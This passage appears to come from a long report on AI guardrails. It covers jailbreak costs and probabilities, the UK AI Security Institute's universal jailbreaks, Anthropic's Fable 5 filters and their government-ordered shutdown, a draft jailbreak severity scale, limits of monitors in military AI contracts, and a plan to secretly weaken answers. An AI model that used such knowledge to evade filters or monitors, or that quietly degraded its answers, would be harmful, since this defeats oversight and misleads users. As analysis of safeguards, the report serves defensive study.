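Experts could still get past guardrails in later tests. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring with its "strongest set of safeguards to date", according to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.5*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had specified. OpenAI then updated its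 safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Six hours of work is a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a group that has spent months planning an attack. That figure is for specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But if a specialist publishes or sells a universal jailbreak, everybody else needs only minutes until the company repairs the weakness, so the speed of repair matters as much as the strength of the filter. The institute sees the main value of strong safeguards as delaying the point when a dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

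An attacker can also switch to another company's model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models by trying random combinations of known techniques. It was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the same research group, FAR.AI, estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. A strong guardrail on one model does little to keep dangerous help away from people if they can get the same help by jailbreaking a rival model at little cost.

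### Fifty attempts at a 4.4% miss rate

Even a low miss rate gives poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.044, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

An attacker can make many more than fifty attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the institute's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to a model before it gave a dangerous answer.

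But real attempts are not independent. The 4.4% is an average over many different attacks. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 4.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do. Someone who copies one attack from a forum and sends it 50 times then has only a 4.4% chance of success, because if the first attempt fails, the other 49 will too. A skilled attacker changes something after each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. And a jailbreak that has worked on one question will probably work on the next. The 89% is therefore too high for someone who repeats a copied attack and may well be too low for a skilled attacker.

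Companies can also limit the number of attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's statement that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse, and that it also uses signals from users' accounts and enforcement. Suppose a company closes an account after five blocked attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of success with one account is:

1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵ ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

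With ten accounts, the attacker is back to 50 attempts and 89%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account. A ban is only a nuisance if a new account requires just a new email address, but opening ten accounts may be too difficult if each requires proof of identity.

Banning accounts is much more effective when the filter already misses very few attacks. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers. At five attempts per account, that many attempts would use up almost 40,000 accounts. The true number would be smaller, because not every failed attempt triggers a block and a specialist needs fewer attempts. Even so, a filter combined with bans can stop an amateur who would get past either one alone.

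### Why most blocked users are harmless

A company that bans people has to be careful, because most of the exchanges that a good filter blocks may be innocent. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and that the filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The number of harmless exchanges it blocks is:

999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500.

If 100 in a million exchanges are harmful, a filter that catches 95.6% of them blocks about 96. If it also blocks about 500 harmless exchanges, only 16% of the roughly 596 blocked exchanges are harmful. If only 10 in a million were harmful, that share would be about 2%, even with an equally accurate filter.

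The figure of 100 is invented. The 0.05% is the refusal rate for Anthropic's latest version, which includes justified refusals, so that system's false-positive rate may be a little lower. But harmful requests are rare enough on a popular chatbot that the general result is hard to avoid. This is a good reason to wait for several blocks before closing an account, and to have a person review the conversations first.

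Five hundred mistaken refusals in a million exchanges are harder to tolerate because they don't fall on everyone equally. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. A chemistry teacher may be wrongly refused every week while most users never are. A much stricter filter would be worse for everyone. At a false-positive rate of 44%, close to the prototype's refusal rate, a million exchanges would include about 440,000 mistaken refusals. A claim about how well a guardrail resists attack therefore means little without the refusal rate of the same version.

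### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

When a company reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, it has shown that those testers did not find one with the time, access and rewards they had. This makes it unlikely that a universal jailbreak is posted on a public forum, or that an ordinary user will stumble on one. It does not show that none exists because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only fail to prove that a defence is broken.

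The total number of hours can also be misleading, because more than 3,000 hours among 183 people is about 16 hours each, or 26 if the central estimate of 4,720 hours is right. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four universal jailbreaks for a guardrail of the same general design, which took an average of 27 hours each. Many people in the first test may therefore have stopped too soon. A company could learn more from a few people working 100 hours each than from many people working 16 hours each.

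Automated searches can miss attacks that work. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model. If none of them works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working combinations. They also tried 500 combinations chosen by experts, and none worked against the two strongest models. They did not test adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI says its result is not a certificate of safety.

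Stronger testers have repeatedly found jailbreaks that others missed. Paid attackers made 569,000 attempts on a two-stage Anthropic system that did not use a probe, and none of their jailbreaks got it to answer all the questions in enough detail. Experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

GPT-5.6 is a similar case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* says that the company used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. According to the security firm Penligent, the same document reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those before release, so they don't contradict the clean result that Timm and colleagues got for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute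 expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

A guardrail can let harmful answers through even if it has no universal jailbreak. The best participant in Anthropic's first test got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this result in a simple model of a weapons project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This protects strongly against a novice who needs help with every step, but a trained chemist who is stuck on only one has a 60% chance of getting the answer.

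## What happened when a public release depended on filters?

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model to the public that it would have withheld without filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use one, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

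Its successor came out on 9 June under two names. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Both are the same underlying model but differ in the constraint layer.

The filters had to block strong hacking abilities. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. The UK AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small company's network if the security was weak and the model already had a way in.

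### How Fable hands over a request

Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). For cybersecurity, they use a probe and a separate classifier in two stages, like the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. If the filters block an exchange in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic (2026), developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can switch on the automatic handover to Opus 4.8.

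A fourth filter, against helping to build advanced AI models, was originally hidden from users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable's answers less effective without telling the user, in an expected 0.03% or so of traffic. Secretly weakening answers is a bad fallback because a researcher who gets a poor one can't tell whether the model failed or the filter caused it. After an outcry, Anthropic switched the filter within days to the same visible handover as the others.

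The handover resembles the switch between controllers in the Simplex architecture, but nobody has verified Opus 4.8, and it isn't harmless. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got it to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks despite its default safeguards. Opus 4.8 is an acceptable fallback only because the public already had it, so handing it a request gives an attacker no new uplift (the ability to do harm that a model adds beyond other available means).

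The switch can also come too late, a failure that a Simplex monitor is designed to prevent. In one test of exploit writing, Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its hacking evaluations when the filters blocked flagged exchanges, so the delay may not have mattered there. Those evaluations did not include attempts to evade the filters.

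### The evidence at launch

Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. The company later acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, so a programmer might go for weeks without a handover while a biologist got one in nearly every session.

The evidence that the filters would withstand attack came from several groups:

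| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more on another technique | An exploit for a Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
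| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks |

In the best-known result, participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but they mostly attacked a weaker model that had the same classifier as Fable and a different probe. They also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. These limits make an attack much harder.

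The institute's result is more informative because its experts attacked the filters that Anthropic was about to release and adapted their methods to them. Within a few hours, they got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test and did not measure how Fable compared with other models. It was still improving its attack on the filters when Fable came out.

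Anthropic expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by the best experts, but had not promised that they would hold indefinitely. It planned to catch attackers before they could use a jailbreak on a large scale, so it began keeping all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who were used to more privacy. The case for release therefore depended on quick repairs as well as strong filters.

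### The shutdown of 12 June

Fable stayed online for three days. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called Trump administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past the filters. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

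Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Fortune (2026), it was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. Breaking the order could bring criminal penalties.

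Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Although the order was about foreigners, Americans also lost access to Fable, and vetted defenders lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to secure their software. An export control is a poor remedy for a filter that can be bypassed, since a jailbreak works equally well for an attacker in the United States.

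### What did the jailbreak prove?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says the report also raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. According to IAPP's summary of Politico's reporting, officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof", and one described export controls as a last resort.

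The government also objected to how Anthropic had reacted. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the jailbreak.

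Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, agreed that the government's response was excessive. The Decoder reports that she considered the technique ordinary defensive prompting, not a jailbreak.

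Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Because a Chinese model could already do this, at least this part of Amazon's findings gave China no new capability.

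This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have. If they tried the technique on easy flaws, an ordinary model could match their results whether or not the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the filters from before and after the episode, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

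The government had a weak case if it relied only on the existence of a bypass, because Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find some, and the UK institute already had. The government's complaint that Anthropic had not taken the report seriously was fairer. A company that justifies a release by promising to repair jailbreaks quickly weakens its own case if it dismisses a report of one, even if the report later turns out to be minor. It is disputed whether Anthropic did dismiss the report. The company says that it received only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics.

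The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a broader criticism in its newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too great a hacking risk for general release. The Center argued that if people can easily jailbreak Fable's filters, Fable may carry the same risk, and that in other industries a foreseeable danger of that size could lead a government to step in. This argument is sound if jailbreaking is easy. But experts needed hours to get Fable to answer a single forbidden question, and in the time they had, they could not get it to carry out a complete attack reliably, which is much closer to what made Mythos dangerous.

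Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though that figure applies only to this one known technique. The classifier also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

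### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's researchers had only got into Fable's "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses mostly help attackers, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant.
- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's job but could do great harm in the wrong hands, such as writing exploits.
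- Low-risk dual uses tend to help defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests, so Anthropic sets Fable's to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, as well as prohibited and high-risk ones. With this margin, a request to write an exploit will trigger the filter even if it looks somewhat more innocent than it is. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier models.

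The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer to the classifier will first let through those it was only just blocking, which are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets through the whole margin but, unlike a universal one, unlocks only a particular dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June to be minor.

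A safety margin serves much the same purpose as the stopping distance in the example of the car and the wall. But nobody can calculate how far the next jailbreak will get, so the width of the margin is a judgement, and users have more requests refused because of it.

A wide margin also makes it harder for outsiders to interpret a failure. Somebody who gets past a filter like Fable's may obtain only what any chatbot would provide, whereas getting past a filter that blocks only dangerous requests releases something dangerous. Amazon, Anthropic and the White House had no agreed way to tell whether anything dangerous had been released.

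### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
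- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are. Going by Anthropic's account of them, Amazon's findings would score zero or close to it.

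Adding the scores can produce strange rankings. Suppose every criterion has a maximum of 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that gives novices slight help with many tasks might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, totaling 13. A secret technique that greatly helps experts with many attacks but takes rare skill to use might score 4, 4, 0 and 0, totaling 8. A government worried about hostile states would probably fear the secret technique more. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a level, though never lower it.

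The score for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but one that lets a model find it today would be at level 0 because every security scanner can detect it.

That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead when applied to a whole industry. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor filters, every jailbreak of Fable becomes less severe on this scale, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each company could then truthfully say that jailbreaks of its own model add little danger, even as the total danger grows.

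### Narrower filters and a pause

After Fable's return, Anthropic mostly made the filters less intrusive. In August, it announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related handovers by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable was still of little use to professional biologists. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

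The next version, Fable 5.1, changed the purpose of the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that anyone may now use the model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic was therefore offering everyone most of what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5. This fits Anthropic's claim that the behaviour had never been the real danger, although Anthropic itself decided what to allow in both cases.

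Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from these filters. Part of the reduction came from the change in policy, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers had become. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but that the filters still produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

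The company also changed its claim about jailbreaks. It had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it said that it had no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, the top level of its own draft scale. That statement would still be true if a jailbreak one level lower existed.

Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule. Until it finished developing a system to store business customers' traffic on their own cloud servers, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the records that it had said would help it detect new kinds of attack.

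Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, with one model released under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic says explicitly that it can offer Fable to all users because of the filters. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

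Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had found that these classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

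The pause has no fixed end date and applies only to new models, so Fable 5.2 stayed available. It is separate from the six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline, which concerns the training of a new model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A filter can become inadequate without getting any worse. If *n* is the number of serious attempts at misuse, *m* is the filter's miss rate and *h* is the average harm from each success, the expected harm is:

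*n* × *m* × *h*

If a new model triples *h*, the miss rate *m* has to fall by two-thirds to keep the harm the same. Anthropic could reduce *m* by blocking more, as it did in June when it blocked almost all biology. But each such step removes more of what makes the new model worth releasing, and in cybersecurity many of the people blocked are defenders.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice Anthropic sets as an example "woefully inadequate" for the more powerful systems it is racing to build. The pause does count in Anthropic's favour, because the company judged its filters too weak and delayed products it could have sold.

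## Who controls the layer, and can it see the facts that matter?

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on using AI models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses, while OpenAI accepted the condition and relied partly on a constraint layer to prevent the uses it opposed.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's usage policy for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave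 the company three days to drop them too, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from contracts for national security systems.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. But he wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". A good enough constraint layer could resolve this objection. He also objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, which a layer could not resolve by making the system more reliable, because surveillance may be most dangerous when it works perfectly.

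### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four protections:

- The models run only in the cloud, and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that it runs and updates.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government.
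- The contract limits what the department may do.

The contract allows the models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but they must not direct autonomous weapons on their own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, for the rule that AI in such weapons must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

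OpenAI's clause on human control forbids less than it seems to, because it requires human control of a weapon only where a law or policy does. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Gallego (2026), a US senator who worries about a hasty rewrite, describes the directive as a set of procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to stop them. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

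The department can also change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published wording supports this for testing, because it cites the directive by date, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

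### Two requests that no text filter can separate

Amodei attacked OpenAI's agreement in a memo to his staff, which soon leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his estimate that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. His technical argument was that a model lacks the information to determine whether there is a human in the loop, whether its data comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people who supplied the data consented.

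Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). The percentages were a guess by a competitor who had just lost a contract. The technical argument is much better, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose two military analysts each upload a table of phone locations, in which random codes replace the phone numbers and the places. Both type the same request: "Which phones were at both site 14 and site 22 on the same day, and where does each one spend the night?" The first analyst's table covers soldiers in a foreign army and comes from a lawful intelligence programme. The second covers Americans who went to two protests, and the agency obtained it without the warrant the law requires. If the tables contain the same codes, the filter receives the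 same text both times.

Let *b* be the probability that the filter blocks this text. It then blocks the lawful request with probability *b* and misses the unlawful one with probability 1 − *b*, so:

miss rate + false-positive rate = (1 − *b*) + *b* = 1

A filter that receives only the text of a request can't distinguish a lawful request from an unlawful one with the same wording, so if it always stops the unlawful one, it also always stops the lawful one. More training can't change this. If 50 of 1,000 such requests are unlawful, a filter that blocks one in ten will stop about 5 unlawful requests and 95 lawful ones.

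Real tables would differ, and some would contain clues to their source, such as American street names. But a user who wants to hide the source can remove many of them, and a filter that relies on the user's description of the data depends on the user's honesty. The same problem arises with weapons. A model that ranks eight vehicles as targets produces the same list whether an officer reads it before deciding or a program sends the first entry to a drone.

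Missing context also causes false positives, and fixing them can depend on knowing who the customer is. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the District Court's order, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise.

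### What architecture and staff can add

OpenAI replies that its classifiers are not the only safeguard. The cloud-only rule doesn't depend on how anyone describes the data. If a drone loses its radio link, it can't use a model in a distant data centre, whatever its operator wants. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, so its agreement could not cover them.

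That argument is strong if the model has to fly the drone, but a model in a data centre could select the target and send the coordinates to a drone with much simpler software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a weapon can be autonomous even if its most capable part stays in the data centre.

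Better architecture could also give the filter the facts it lacks. A weapon could require an officer's signed approval before firing. A database could label each table with its source and the legal authority under which it was obtained, and a filter that receives the label could easily tell the two analysts' requests apart. The labels would work well when an analyst uploads the wrong file, but much less well if the department has decided to break the rules, because the department would supply them.

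Staff can ask questions that a classifier can't, but they can't ask about everything. Suppose the department sends 10,000 requests a day and an engineer needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour days. One person could review about 1% of them. If a surveillance programme makes 500 requests, the chance that at least one is in a random 1% sample is:

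1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

Sampling could therefore be quite effective against mass surveillance, if the engineer can tell where the data came from. It would be almost useless against a single unlawful strike, which would have a 1% chance of being sampled and might be over before anyone read the sample.

OpenAI said it was "confident that this cannot happen", referring to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But a few days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Decoder reports that the two sides had three months to settle questions including the technical safety mechanisms. OpenAI's confidence was therefore premature, at least as far as it rested on those mechanisms.

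OpenAI also strengthened the contract on 2 March. The new terms exclude intelligence agencies such as the NSA and prohibit using the models "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. Lawyers pointed out that the word "intentionally" might still permit surveillance that the government calls incidental. It also makes the rule harder to enforce with a filter, because identical requests can have different intentions behind them.

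### Later contracts and rulings

Google gave the government more control than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that in April Google agreed to "all lawful use" and to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Under the wording reported in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

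The three companies' arrangements differ in what they forbid and in who can enforce it:

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control over filters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | A monitor scores prompts but can't block them |
| OpenAI | Contract prohibits models from directing weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates the filters |
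| Google | Contract says the system should not be used without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts the filters at the government's request |

Anthropic had the strictest contract but almost no technical means of enforcing it. The District Court's order describes the limit as purely contractual. The military used special models called Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not view the prompts or even the monitor's scores for them. OpenAI had claimed that other AI companies reduced their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The order largely supports this claim for Claude Gov.

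The order also undermines the government's main technical complaint against Anthropic. In a March memo, the Pentagon warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon's concern applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI runs classifiers on live requests and can update them.

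A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority about the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is a reasonable worry about any layer whose fallback is to refuse. An army that depends on a model to detect incoming missiles can't wait while a company reviews a false positive. But Claude Gov's monitor couldn't block anything, so an unexpected refusal would have had to come from the model's training.

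Lawfare reports that the government also worried about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products. A separate layer has an advantage here because the customer can ask for its rules and test it separately. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both took this as support for the Pentagon, but Anthropic had concluded from much the same fact that nobody should put the model in charge of a weapon.

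The White House memorandum of June makes it harder for an AI company to keep control of a layer. It requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that OpenAI controls seems to give it that power if the classifier can block military requests. But the phrase about approval might apply to all of these actions, in which case the government could approve a filter that blocks requests. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

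Both sides have a good argument about control. Soldiers need tools that a company can't switch off in the middle of a battle. But a layer that the government can loosen whenever it likes doesn't constrain the government. The Pentagon has the same conflict of interest that Matthias saw in armies that write the rules for their own robots. A Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic had offered a compromise in December 2025 that would have the department phone the company for permission to make an exception. A phone call could supply context that a filter lacks, but it would also give a private company a say in military operations as they happened.

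Rules from outside the Pentagon could avoid this choice. A Senate committee has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Outsiders also know little about the existing limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, and Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in the contracts. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn.

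### Turning an ethical robot against its user

Whoever controls a layer may be able to remove it or reverse what it does. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated the reversal in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), using two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human player who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and had an "ethical layer" meant to help the player.

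About once a second, the layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where the player and the robot would end up after each action, on the assumption that the player would follow the robot's advice. It then scored each of the two outcomes with this formula:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores more than 0.99. The layer enforced the action with the highest value whenever the values of the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

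Vanderelst and Winfield ran three experiments and changed only the line of code that turns the scores into a value:

| Robot | Value of an action | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, and the player switches |
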